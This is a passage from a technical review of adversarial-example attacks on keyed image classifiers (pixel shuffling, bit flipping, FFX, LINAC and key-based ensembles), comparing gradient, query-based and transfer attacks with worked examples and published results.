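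Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the defence rounds pixel values and so has no slope to follow.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop of computations, through which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

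Pixel shuffling doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Its gradient exists, is the same on every run and passes through a single harmless step, so anyone with the key can compute it exactly. An attacker without the key gets an incorrect gradient because they lack information, not because the function is defective. Athalye and colleagues assumed that attackers knew everything except random choices made at test time, so their results do not directly cover a secret key. They noted that one defence they broke, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones, might be stronger if the attacker lacked complete information about the process.

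But they also argued that any convincing threat model should let the attacker query the system, and AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model does not allow queries under the correct key.

Their paper lists five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Keyed classifiers very clearly show at least one of them, which is that attacks that use no gradients do better than attacks that use them. Square Attack did so in the 2024 tests by Iijima and colleagues. Another sign is that attacks still fail when the perturbation budget is very large. AprilPyone and Kiya's PGD attack on shuffled ImageNet models succeeded on only about 28% of pictures at 32/255, although it had succeeded every time against the undefended network at 8/255.

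Passing all five checks would not have ruled out gradient obfuscation in the defence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checks do not cover every case, although many papers had treated them as sufficient.

A stricter approach is to test the attack itself. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, replace a classifier's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size. They then run the attack used in the defence's original evaluation. If it cannot find such an example, its failure on the real classifier is not evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test.

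### Replacing the transformation with the identity

Athalye and colleagues' remedy for shattered gradients is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Many defences clean up a picture before classifying it, for instance with JPEG compression. Call this step g. It may have no usable gradient, but it gives back nearly the same picture, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker therefore runs the real defence forwards, and on the way back treats g as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged:

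∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

Each gradient BPDA uses is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. BPDA reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that purifies images with a generative model, to 9% on CIFAR-10, from a previously reported 46% under attack.

AprilPyone and Kiya argue that the trick fails against a keyed defence because a scrambled picture does not resemble the original. An attacker who treats P as the identity on the backward pass leaves Pᵀ out of the gradient, and so computes ∇f(Px) but applies it to the wrong pixels. In the four-pixel example, this produces the step that left the score unchanged.

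An attacker could avoid this by using a better approximation than the identity, but BPDA also needs the true forward pass, which here requires the key. When Athalye and colleagues approximated the transformation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which they had broken using the true forward pass. Rusu and colleagues identify this dependence on the true forward pass as the reason keyed transformations hinder standard adaptive attacks.

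Another reason Taran and colleagues wanted protected hardware is that an attacker who could observe the secret step's output could apply BPDA or train a differentiable stand-in for that step.

### Averaging over keys

For defences that make random choices, Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. The attacker draws many random transformations t, computes a gradient for each and follows the average:

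∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

Here E stands for the average over the random choices. One of the defences randomly resized and padded each picture, and its designers had considered an attack over a large number of these choices computationally impossible. The designers' own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and EOT reduced that to 0%.

EOT works well against random resizing because the system might use any of the transformations the attacker draws. A picture that fools the classifier under most resizings will probably fool it under the next one. By contrast, a single keyed classifier uses the same key every time, and its network can classify only pictures scrambled with that key. An attacker who draws other keys is therefore attacking systems that nobody has deployed.

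A linear model shows how little survives the averaging. Suppose a block has n values and the network multiplies them by weights w₁ to wₙ. Each guessed key assigns the same weights to the pixels in a different order. Over all n! orders, every weight lands on every pixel equally often, so each pixel ends up with the same average gradient:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

The attacker learns only the block's mean weight, which indicates whether to lighten or darken the whole block. In the four-pixel example the mean is 0.5, so the attacker lowers every pixel by 0.11. The score falls by 0.22, to 0.78, and the answer is still "cat".

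For a block of 48 values with positive and negative weights equally common, this uniform step typically has about a seventh of the effect of the correct one. The attacker also can't exploit colour, because the red, green and blue values in the block all get the same step. Bit flipping leaves the attacker with even less, because half of the keys reverse the sign of any given weight, so in a linear model the average over all keys is exactly zero.

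Real networks are not linear, but the results for shuffling and flipping fit this account. AprilPyone and Kiya averaged PGD gradients over 30 guessed keys at M = 4. The attack success rate was 1.70% for shuffling and 1.58% for flipping, both lower than with a single guessed key. Averaging over only 30 keys also leaves a good deal of random error in the gradient.

For FFX, averaging gradients over guessed keys raised the attack's success rate from 1.96% to 5.24%. This may be because ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through a lookup table, so each guessed key gives a gradient only for the half of the positions it leaves unencrypted. Averaging would then fill in these gaps instead of cancelling the signal.

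*DRIFT* (2025) also links the success of averaging to how much the gradients agree, because an attacker can use EOT to find directions that many transformations share. Its defence trains a set of image filters so that their gradients point in different directions, and the paper proves that adversarial examples transfer less well between the filters when their gradients agree less. Gradients through different random permutations agree little even without such training.

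### The adversarial examples are still there

An attacker without the key cannot compute the right gradient, but the key does not remove any adversarial examples. This is easy to prove for pixel shuffling.

Let u = Px be the shuffled picture. Suppose the network f mislabels u + η, where η is some change no larger than ε. Now unshuffle that change, setting δ = Pᵀη, and add it to the original picture. The defended system shuffles the result, and since PPᵀ cancels out,

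F(x + δ) = f(Px + PPᵀη) = f(u + η)

The defended system therefore makes the same mistake. The changes δ and η contain the same numbers in a different order, so they are equally large by either the largest single change or the sum of squares. The new picture also stays within the valid range of pixel values whenever u + η does.

In the four-pixel example, changing the shuffled picture by −0.11, +0.11, −0.11 and +0.11 fools f. Swapping the last two numbers gives the successful step in the table.

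The argument for bit flipping is almost the same. Raising a pixel by 0.02 lowers its flipped value by 0.02. To carry an adversarial example back to the original picture, one reverses the sign of the change wherever the key flips a value, which leaves the size of the change the same.

Both arguments also work in reverse, so the smallest change that fools the keyed system F is exactly as large as the smallest change that fools f, the network inside it. That network was trained in the ordinary way on scrambled pictures, with nothing to make it resist small changes, and Square Attack's success in 2024 confirms that at least one such network is very fragile. Someone with the key could run PGD on f in the normal way.

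Without the key, an attacker has to find adversarial examples another way. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) acknowledges that black-box attacks can estimate gradients without the key. Attackers who have the model's weights can also train a substitute for the secret step. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* acknowledges that carefully designed adaptive attacks can defeat the earlier keyed defence.

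The proof does not cover FFX, because a lookup table does not preserve distances. A small change to an encrypted value often produces a number that does not correspond to any brightness. AprilPyone and Kiya encountered this problem when they added adversarial noise to FFX-encrypted pictures and then decrypted them. The distortion was so obvious that they did not count the results as valid adversarial examples.

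FFX only shrinks the values in the unencrypted half of each block, so a change of up to 8/255 in the original image becomes at most about 2/255 at the network's input. If changes that small, at those positions alone, can fool the network, then the FFX system has adversarial examples too.

LINAC is even further from meeting the proof's conditions. Its encoding is nonlinear and lossy, and most possible sets of activations do not correspond to any picture. An attacker might find a tiny change to the activations that fools the classifier, but there may be no picture within the budget that produces it. LINAC also trains a small network on each image. Athalye and colleagues associate long loops of this kind with vanishing and exploding gradients, so even an attacker with the key could have trouble computing a useful gradient.

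## Why attacks by query need no key

An attacker who steals the weights has to guess the key before computing a gradient, and a wrong guess makes the gradient inaccurate. If the attacker can instead send pictures to the running system, and the provider holds the key, the system scrambles each picture correctly before classifying it. Each answer therefore comes from the true function F(x) = f(Px), and the attacker can measure how F changes by comparing the answers to two slightly different pictures, without knowing or approximating P.

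The attacker can also try out each altered picture on the real system before using it.

None of this helps an outsider when users supply the key, though a paying customer who turns hostile can do everything described below.

### Measuring the gradient one pixel at a time

Each entry of the gradient is a rate of change, so an attacker can measure it by raising one pixel value by a small amount h and seeing how much the score moves:

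gradient at pixel j ≈ ( F(x with pixel j raised by h) − F(x) ) / h

In the four-pixel example, the network's weights are 4, −1, 2 and −3, the secret key swaps the last two pixels, and every pixel starts at 0.5. Suppose the attacker knows none of this but can see the score. Five queries with h = 0.01 give:

| Picture sent | Score returned | Change divided by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | |
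| Pixel 1 raised | 1.04 | 4 |
| Pixel 2 raised | 0.99 | −1 |
| Pixel 3 raised | 0.97 | −3 |
| Pixel 4 raised | 1.02 | 2 |

The last column is exactly the gradient that someone with the key would compute, although the attacker does not know that the key swaps two pixels. Moving each pixel by 0.11 against the sign of its entry in that column lowers the score to −0.1, and the answer changes from "cat" to "dog".

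The result is exact only because this classifier is linear. For a real network it is a good approximation when h is small. The bigger obstacle is the number of queries. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 3,073 queries, and a PGD attack with 20 steps takes 61,460. For a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high, one gradient takes more than 150,000 queries.

Researchers have found several ways to use fewer queries. Most use the margin, which is the system's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The picture becomes an adversarial example once the margin drops below zero. In the four-pixel example, the score itself can serve as the margin.

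### SPSA: nudging every pixel at once

SPSA stands for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, an optimisation method from 1992. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack on image classifiers. The attacker picks a random direction v, a list with +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and sends two pictures, one moved slightly along v and one moved slightly against it. If m is the margin, the estimate of the gradient is

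g = ( m(x + hv) − m(x − hv) ) / 2h × v

The attacker averages this over many random directions, moves the image a step against the average, brings it back within the perturbation budget, and repeats the process.

In the four-pixel example, take v = (+1, +1, −1, −1). The two scores are 1.04 and 0.96, so the rate of change is 4 and the estimate is (4, 4, −4, −4), which has two of its four signs wrong. A luckier second direction, (+1, −1, −1, +1), has a rate of change of 10 and gives (10, −10, −10, 10). The average of the two estimates is (7, −3, −7, 3), in which the second direction counts for more because it changed the score more. All four signs are now right, after four queries.

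In general, each pixel's own effect enters its entry in the estimate with the correct sign every time, while the effects of the other pixels enter with random signs and tend to cancel, though slowly. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture mattered equally, averaging over 256 directions would still leave noise about three and a half times as large as each true entry. The attack still works because a step along such a rough estimate lowers the margin on average, and the attacker takes many steps.

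Uesato and colleagues used SPSA on defences that put a step that is hard to differentiate before the classifier, so their results closely parallel the keyed case. One defence compressed each image as a JPEG, a step with no usable gradient. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network with a budget of 2/255, then compressed, left ImageNet accuracy at 15%. SPSA treated the compression and network as a single black box and cut accuracy to 0%. It also cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, from 75% to 10% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues' attack on PixelDefend needed the defence's true forward pass, and a system whose provider holds the key runs that pass every time the attacker queries it.

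Uesato and colleagues found that the attack on PixelDefend took a lot of computation, and said that gradient-free methods are generally orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient methods.

### NATTACK: learning where the bad pictures are

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, gave up on estimating the gradient at a point. Their attack looks for a whole cloud of altered pictures, centred near the original, in which a randomly drawn picture is likely to fool the classifier. The cloud is a normal distribution with a fixed width σ, and the attacker learns its centre μ. One round goes as follows:

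1. Draw b lists of random noise, z₁ to z_b, and form the candidates μ + σzᵢ.
2. Convert each candidate into a valid picture and clip it to the perturbation budget.
3. Send all b pictures to the system and record their margins.
4. Standardise the margins by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the results m̂ᵢ.
5. Move the centre, with a step size η:

μ ← μ − (η / bσ) × Σ m̂ᵢ zᵢ

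A candidate with a lower margin than the others shifts the centre towards itself, and one with a higher margin shifts it away. In the four-pixel example, candidates that darken pixel 1 and lighten pixel 3 have the lowest margins, so the centre moves towards them.

Averaging over a cloud smooths out sudden jumps in a function. The attacker also clips the pictures before measuring them, so the measurements already reflect the budget. Both details seem to matter. Against a defence that combined adversarial training with a stepped encoding of pixel values, NATTACK succeeded on 91.2% of pictures, compared with 42.3% for an earlier query attack that estimated gradients.

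Li and colleagues tested NATTACK against 13 published defences. It succeeded on every picture for six of them and on more than 90% for another five. Its success rate was lower against PGD adversarial training, at 47.9%, and a variant of it, at 75.3%. The same program attacked all 13, whereas Athalye and colleagues had designed each attack for a particular defence. Somebody using NATTACK on a keyed classifier would not need to know that it has a key.

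The method uses many queries. Li and colleagues sent 300 pictures per round for up to 600 rounds, or up to 180,000 queries for one photograph, although the attack often succeeded in fewer than 100 rounds when it had a good starting point.

### Square Attack: keep whatever helps

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, found that a cruder method needs far fewer queries. It doesn't estimate a gradient at all:

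1. Start by adding vertical stripes, one pixel wide, each at the full budget of +ε or −ε in each colour.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and for each colour choose at random to set the change inside it to +ε or −ε.
3. Send the picture. If the margin fell, keep the new square, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

In the four-pixel example, each "square" can be a single pixel. The attacker starts with all four raised by 0.11, which gives a score of 1.22. Lowering pixel 1 to the other end of its budget reduces the score to 0.34, so the attacker keeps the change. Lowering pixel 2 raises the score to 0.56, and lowering pixel 3 instead raises it to 1.00, so the attacker undoes both. Lowering pixel 4 reduces the score to −0.1, which changes the answer to "dog". The attacker made five queries and used the scores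 only to see which of two pictures scored lower.

Andriushchenko and colleagues changed square patches of pixels because the filters in convolutional networks process small neighbourhoods, and a square covers more complete neighbourhoods than any other shape of the same area. When they scattered the same number of changed pixels at random over the image, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

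Shuffling inside blocks should interfere with this a little, since it breaks up any square smaller than a block. Large squares mostly stay intact because the blocks don't move. With the paper's settings, the first squares on a picture 224 pixels wide are about 50 pixels across, much wider than a 16-pixel block. Even when shuffling breaks up a square, the attacker still keeps only the changes that lower the margin.

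Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three ordinary ImageNet networks with a limit of 10,000 queries and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of pictures. Successful attacks took an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries on the three networks. On the third network the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone fooled it at least half the time.

### Attacks that see only the label

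A provider might return only a label and keep the scores private. *Beware the Black-Box*, a comparison of nine defences, calls attacks on such a system "decision-based", as opposed to "score-based" attacks like the three above. (*Beware the Black-Box* keeps both apart from attacks in which the attacker trains a model of their own.)

Far from any boundary between classes, labels say nothing about small changes, since a slightly altered cat is still a "cat". Exactly at the boundary, however, the smallest nudge decides the label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used this to estimate the direction of the gradient from labels alone. As *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes the method, the attacker first adds random noise until the label changes, however ugly the result. A binary search between this picture and the original then finds the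 boundary. There the attacker sends copies nudged in random directions u and averages them, counting a direction as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right:

direction ≈ average of (±1) × u

The attacker steps in that direction, searches back towards the original for the boundary, and repeats. The picture stays on or just across the boundary and gets closer to the original with each round. PGD instead starts inside the budget and looks for an error.

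In the four-pixel example, suppose the attacker happens to find the picture (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5), which the system labels "dog". Its changes of 0.2 are well over the budget of 0.11. The attacker searches the line between this picture and the original, halving the interval seven times, and finds a point almost exactly on the boundary, near (0.36, 0.5, 0.64, 0.5). Raising each pixel there by 0.01, one at a time, gives the labels "cat", "dog", "dog" and "cat". These labels correspond to the signs of the true gradient, which are plus, minus, minus and plus. Applying those signs to the original picture produces the same successful step as before. The attack takes about a dozen queries and uses no scores.

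A label carries much less information than a list of scores, so label-only attacks generally need more queries. Chen and colleagues report that their attack needs significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks. The published query tests on keyed classifiers by AprilPyone and Kiya and by Iijima and colleagues all used attacks that use scores, so they don't measure how much a keyed system would gain by hiding its scores.

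### What happened to keyed classifiers

The clearest comparison is still the 2024 test by Iijima and colleagues. One keyed vision transformer kept 93.78% accuracy under APGD-CE, and 94.01% and 97.49% under the other two gradient attacks in AutoAttack, but only 0.43% under Square Attack, which relies on queries. The keyed network did no better under Square Attack, and if anything slightly worse, than a vision transformer without a key, which kept 0.85%.

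On a network that does not obscure its gradients, the gap is small and favours PGD. Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA for an adversarially trained network, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of pictures. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar gap for another adversarially trained network, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, even with SPSA running in batches of 8,192. Because an attack with a correct gradient is normally stronger than a query attack, a query attack that wins by 93 percentage points shows that the gradient attack did not have a correct gradient.

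AprilPyone and Kiya had already seen their own defence fail in this way. In November 2020, in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, they ran three query attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255. The attack success rates were:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.45% | 100.00% | 99.64% | 99.19% |
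| Pixel shuffling, M = 4 | 91.84% | 99.71% | 99.90% | 98.86% |
| Whole-image permutation | 65.16% | 99.70% | 99.40% | 98.80% |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.80% | 33.47% | 40.06% | 33.50% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 29.47% | 20.48% | 31.87% |

(Feature scattering is another form of adversarial training.)

The rows for the two keyed classifiers are nearly identical to the row for no defence. The size of the key space made no difference either. Permuting the whole image allows far more keys than shuffling 48 values in a block, but it failed just as completely.

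The table also reverses AprilPyone and Kiya's comparison from a month earlier, in which their keyed networks easily beat adversarial training against PGD attacks made without the key. Under NATTACK, fast adversarial training would still classify about half of the test pictures correctly, and pixel shuffling about one in a thousand. Adversarial training alters how the network responds to small changes in a picture, which helps however the attacker finds them. A key only stops the attacker from calculating which changes to make, and a query attack finds them by testing pictures on the network. AprilPyone and Kiya responded by combining models trained under different keys.

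### How many queries it took

The limits in the November 2020 tests were very different for the three attacks, although the success rates were nearly equal:

| Attack | Queries per round | Rounds | Most queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 512 (two for each of 256 directions) | 100 | 51,200 |
| NATTACK | 300 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Square | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The SPSA figure assumes two queries per direction, following Uesato and colleagues' description of the algorithm. Even 51,200 queries are a sixth of the number an attacker would need to measure 100 gradients one pixel value at a time.

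These are upper limits, and the average successful attack may have used far fewer queries, as it did in the ImageNet tests of Square Attack. The attacks date from 2018 and 2019. An attacker can choose whichever method needs the fewest queries, so newer methods can only reduce the number required.

Whether 2,000 queries is a lot depends on how the classifier is deployed. An online service can charge for queries, detect a customer who sends 2,000 near-identical images, and make its answers less precise or restrict them. Someone who has bought a device with the key sealed inside can run the queries overnight, provided they can read its labels or scores. If every device has its own key, the adversarial images they find may not fool other devices.

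### Two results for one defence

In October 2020, AprilPyone and Kiya reported that against pixel shuffling at M = 4, NATTACK succeeded on 0.20% of pictures and SPSA on 3.00%. In those later tests, in November, NATTACK succeeded on 99.90% and SPSA on 99.71%.

A stronger attack cannot be the reason. Both papers used the same SPSA settings, and NATTACK was allowed 500 rounds in October but only 100 in November, so it had five times as many queries when it failed. The classifiers also appear to be the same or nearly the same. Both are ResNet-18 networks trained in the same way, with a clean accuracy of 91.84%.

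The threat models differ. The October attackers used keys of their own and saw no output computed under the correct one. In November the provider held the key, and the attackers saw the outputs of the working system. The likely explanation is that the October attacks explored f(Qx), for some wrong key Q, and found pictures that would fool a system using Q. The real system scrambled those pictures with P instead, so the attackers' changes landed in the wrong places. This is an inference from the two threat models, since the November paper does not discuss the earlier figures.

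The October results for bit flipping fit this explanation, since the key seems to matter little once the blocks are large. NATTACK's success rate was 0.70% at M = 2 and 0.20% at M = 4, but 32.50% at M = 8 and 71.80% at M = 16.

The wrong key may also have made NATTACK stop too soon. The attack ends when it finds a picture that the system mislabels, and a network that receives a wrongly scrambled picture may mislabel it from the start. The attacker would then be left with a picture that had hardly changed in any useful direction. That could be why NATTACK did worse than SPSA in October but slightly better in November.

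Running the same attack on the same network with a wrong key and then with the right one would settle the question. Until someone does this, the November figures apply when the provider holds the key, and the October figures apply when an outsider has to supply the key but doesn't have it.

### FFX and LINAC

The low attack success rates against FFX encryption need the same caution. At M = 4, NATTACK succeeded on 2.10% of images and SPSA on 2.45%, but both figures come from the October paper, where the attackers used their own key. The November tests covered only pixel shuffling and whole-image permutation, so neither paper shows how well FFX resists attack when the provider applies the key.

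There is little reason to expect FFX to do much better. It replaces half the pixel values using a lookup table, so the score may jump erratically when those values change. That could spoil SPSA's estimates, which rely on small changes having small effects. But Square Attack only compares scores, and NATTACK averages over jumps. The table also stays the same between queries, so a change to the image that worked once will work again.

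Rusu and colleagues tested LINAC, their defence that fits a small network to each picture, with Square Attack, but they ran the attack on substitute models with other keys and then tried the resulting pictures on the real classifier. LINAC's accuracy was still 75.91% after attacks from ten substitute models. Under their threat model, the attacker cannot see the real classifier's outputs. They say that most effective attacks depend on approximating the target's outputs, and that denying access to those outputs is a promising way to hinder such attacks. Their paper reports no test in which the attacker queries LINAC under the correct key.

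Such a test would be slower than usual because LINAC doubles the work of classifying a picture, and the boundaries between its classes look rougher than an ordinary network's. It would still be feasible, because LINAC always gives the same picture the same answer. PixelDefend also ran a long optimisation on every picture before classifying it, and SPSA reduced its accuracy to 10%.

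## Combining models trained under different keys

Query attacks beat a single keyed classifier because the attacker can keep testing images until one is misclassified. A defender can make this harder by training several networks, each on images scrambled with its own key. The system runs every incoming image through all of them and combines their answers. If a change that fools one network rarely fools another, the other networks will outvote the fooled one.

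In the four-pixel example, the step that turns "cat" into "dog" under the secret key does so under only four of the 24 possible keys. An attacker who fools one such classifier therefore has a one-in-six chance of fooling another with the same weights and a random key.

In practice, a defender trains each network under its own key, and training can cancel the key's effect. A linear classifier trained on shuffled pictures learns the same weights in shuffled order, so the shuffle and the classifier together compute the same function of the original picture under every key. A change to the picture that fools one copy then fools them all. Different keys give different classifiers only if something in the network or its training stops it from undoing the scrambling, so a defender has to test whether models trained under different keys fail on different pictures.

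### Transfer between differently keyed models

Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with pixels shuffled in 4 × 4 blocks. They ran the four attacks in AutoAttack on it with the correct key and a budget of 8/255, then tried the resulting pictures on other ResNet-18 networks. The success rates cover only pictures that both networks had labelled correctly before the attack:

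| Network receiving the pictures | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, M = 4, same key | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.81% | 100.00% |
| Shuffling, M = 4, different key | 25.84% | 15.28% | 0.27% | 15.79% |
| Shuffling, M = 8 | 13.61% | 9.80% | 0.12% | 16.67% |
| Shuffling, M = 16 | 6.58% | 4.70% | 0.06% | 12.92% |
| Bit flipping, M = 4 | 8.37% | 6.14% | 0.14% | 16.02% |
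| FFX encryption, M = 4 | 4.44% | 2.61% | 1.22% | 8.72% |
| No key | 9.70% | 6.73% | 0.16% | 11.66% |

The best direct evidence for combining keyed models is that changing only the key cut the success rate of APGD-CE from 100% to about 26%. Also changing the block size or the method reduced it further.

The FAB-T column is weaker evidence for the defence than it appears, because FAB-T images hardly transfer even between models without keys. The attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its images only just fool the network they were made for. When images made for an ordinary ResNet-18 were tested on an ordinary ResNet-50, FAB-T succeeded on 1.35% of them and APGD-CE on 97.08%.

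The Square Attack results also give only limited evidence about the effect of keys. Square's pictures transferred between the same two ordinary networks 21.74% of the time, not much more than the 15.79% between differently keyed networks. That comparison changes the architecture as well as the key, but it suggests that pictures made by this query attack transfer poorly even without keys.

Transfer from unkeyed models to keyed ones is a more serious problem. When Tanaka and colleagues used APGD-CE to make adversarial images on an ordinary, unkeyed ResNet-18, 99.29% of them fooled the network with 4 × 4 shuffling. At M = 16, the rate was still 56.04% for shuffling and 24.37% for FFX. An attacker can train an ordinary network without the key, and changes that fool one keyed network on nearly every image would probably fool several others of the same kind.

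Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels wide may partly explain this. Each original pixel then covers a 7 × 7 area, so shuffling inside a 4 × 4 block mostly mixes up colours and leaves shapes alone. The asymmetry is harder to explain. Perhaps a change tailored to one secret shuffle acts like noise on every other network, while a change made using an ordinary network is smoother and survives the shuffling.

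On ImageNet, the outcome depended on how the defender had trained the models. MaungMaung and colleagues gave the attacker a copy of the pre-trained vision transformer, fine-tuned under a guessed key, and ran AutoAttack on the copy with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy of the real keyed models on the resulting pictures was:

| Block size | Whole model fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.45% | 51.56% |
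| 8 | 80.68% | 7.62% |
| 16 | 79.58% | 0.73% |

Two models trained with LoRA under different keys can fail on almost exactly the same images. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA's small additions to the weights do not fully capture the keyed transformation. This is a problem for ensembles, since LoRA would otherwise be the obvious efficient way to train many keyed models.

### Key-based diversified aggregation

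Taran's group in Geneva published the first ensembles of this kind in 2019, in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*. They first gave each of up to 25 networks its own permutation of the whole image and summed the outputs. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the error fell from 47.03% with one network to 39.00% with 25. Summing did not make up for the damage permutation did to the images, since the same network without a key had an error of only 21%.

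They then moved the key to a different representation of the picture. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine grain. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number that gives its strength. The system, which Taran's group calls key-based diversified aggregation, works like this:

1. Transform the picture and divide the coefficients into four equal groups, one for coarse patterns and three for finer vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail.
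2. In each channel (one key and one network), use the key to reverse the signs of some coefficients in one of the three finer groups.
3. Transform the result back into a picture and give it to the network trained under that key.
4. Add up the scores from all the networks and return the class with the highest total.

Reversing a sign swaps the light and dark bands of one wave pattern. Each group has 16 × 16 = 256 coefficients for a CIFAR-10 picture, which allows 2²⁵⁶ keys per channel. The picture stays recognisable because the coarse patterns do not change. The clean error was 21.2% with three networks and 18.6% with twelve, the latter slightly better than the unprotected network. Reversing signs across the whole transform, including the coarse patterns, did about as badly as permuting pixels.

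Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering*, tested the design on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. For the transfer test they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. For the query test they used OnePixel, which alters one, three or five pixels by any amount and searches for the best choice by evolving a population of candidates. The errors were:

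| Test | Unprotected | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, transfer test | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest sum of squares | 100% | 22.42% | 21.04% |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest pixels | 100% | 24.58% | 23.03% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest maximum change | 100% | 22.80% | 21.21% |
| Clean pictures, query test (VGG16) | 10.7% | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| OnePixel, one pixel | 58.04% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
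| OnePixel, five pixels | 79.02% | 12.1% | 9.1% |

With ResNet-18 networks, nine channels cut the error under the five-pixel attack from 59.74% to 7.8%, the same as on clean pictures.

Neither test isolates the effect of the keys, although the numbers look excellent. The Carlini–Wagner pictures have the same weakness as those from FAB-T, since they only just fool the attacker's own network. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses*, ran the necessary control by trying the same pictures on a second ordinary network with no defence and different starting weights. The pictures mostly failed there too, so their failure against a defended network is little evidence that the defence works.

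In the OnePixel test, the system filtered each picture before applying any key. The filter replaces any pixel that differs too much from the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and OnePixel creates exactly such pixels. Taran and colleagues did not report results for the filter alone. On MNIST, the earlier system without the filter misclassified 17% to 19% of digits under the fewest-pixels attack, compared with 0.5% of clean digits. With the filter, only about 2.5% to 5.5% of such attacks succeeded. The filter probably accounts for much of the system's success against OnePixel as well.

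The 2020 paper also took adversarial images that OnePixel had made by attacking one complete ensemble and tested them on another with different keys. With the same filter in place, the images raised the error by at most 0.5 percentage points.

Taran and colleagues also claim that an attacker cannot find a single change that tricks all the classifiers at once. The design gives reason to doubt this, because the coarse quarter of the coefficients reaches every network unaltered, so a change built from coarse patterns reaches them all intact. Reversing signs also leaves a perturbation's sum of squares unchanged, so each network has as many adversarial examples by that measure as it would without the key. A 2022 attack using a learned substitute was a harder test of this design.

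### The nine-model vote

In November 2020, AprilPyone and Kiya showed that query attacks can defeat a single keyed classifier, and they proposed a remedy in the same paper. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* describes nine ResNet-18 networks, each trained on images shuffled with its own key. The networks vote, and the label with the most votes is the final answer. Users see class probabilities from only one of the nine, the front-end model.

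The front-end model uses blocks 16 pixels wide and the others use blocks 2 pixels wide. Small blocks hardly affect accuracy, so eight accurate networks decide the label and the front-end model's poor accuracy costs little. AprilPyone and Kiya also tried other block sizes, with nine networks each time and a budget of 8/255:

| Front-end M | M of the other eight | Clean accuracy | SPSA success | NATTACK success | Square success |
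|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 95.56% | 8.90% | 1.73% | 0.82% |
| 8 | 2 | 95.31% | 17.39% | 1.46% | 3.46% |
| 4 | 2 | 95.30% | 30.95% | 6.45% | 7.12% |
| 2 | 2 | 95.38% | 58.33% | 9.21% | 11.32% |
| 4 | 4 | 93.17% | 34.29% | 8.98% | 10.38% |
| 8 | 8 | 88.47% | 44.52% | 8.90% | 16.05% |
| 16 | 16 | 79.63% | 25.71% | 6.18% | 16.49% |

The first row is the version they recommend. The same three attacks had succeeded on about 99% or more of pictures against a single keyed network.

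Since single keyed networks fall so easily, the attacks presumably fooled the front-end model nearly every time. If so, the success rates in the table mostly measure how often a change made to fool that model also fools enough of the others. The results would then agree with those of Tanaka and colleagues. Attacks still transfer often when only the key differs, as in the fourth row, and less often when the block size differs.

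More networks helped surprisingly little. With the recommended block sizes, accuracy under attack was:

| Networks | Clean | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.46% | 83.69% | 92.14% | 90.59% |
| 5 | 95.28% | 86.44% | 93.89% | 92.86% |
| 7 | 95.36% | 87.13% | 94.20% | 93.24% |
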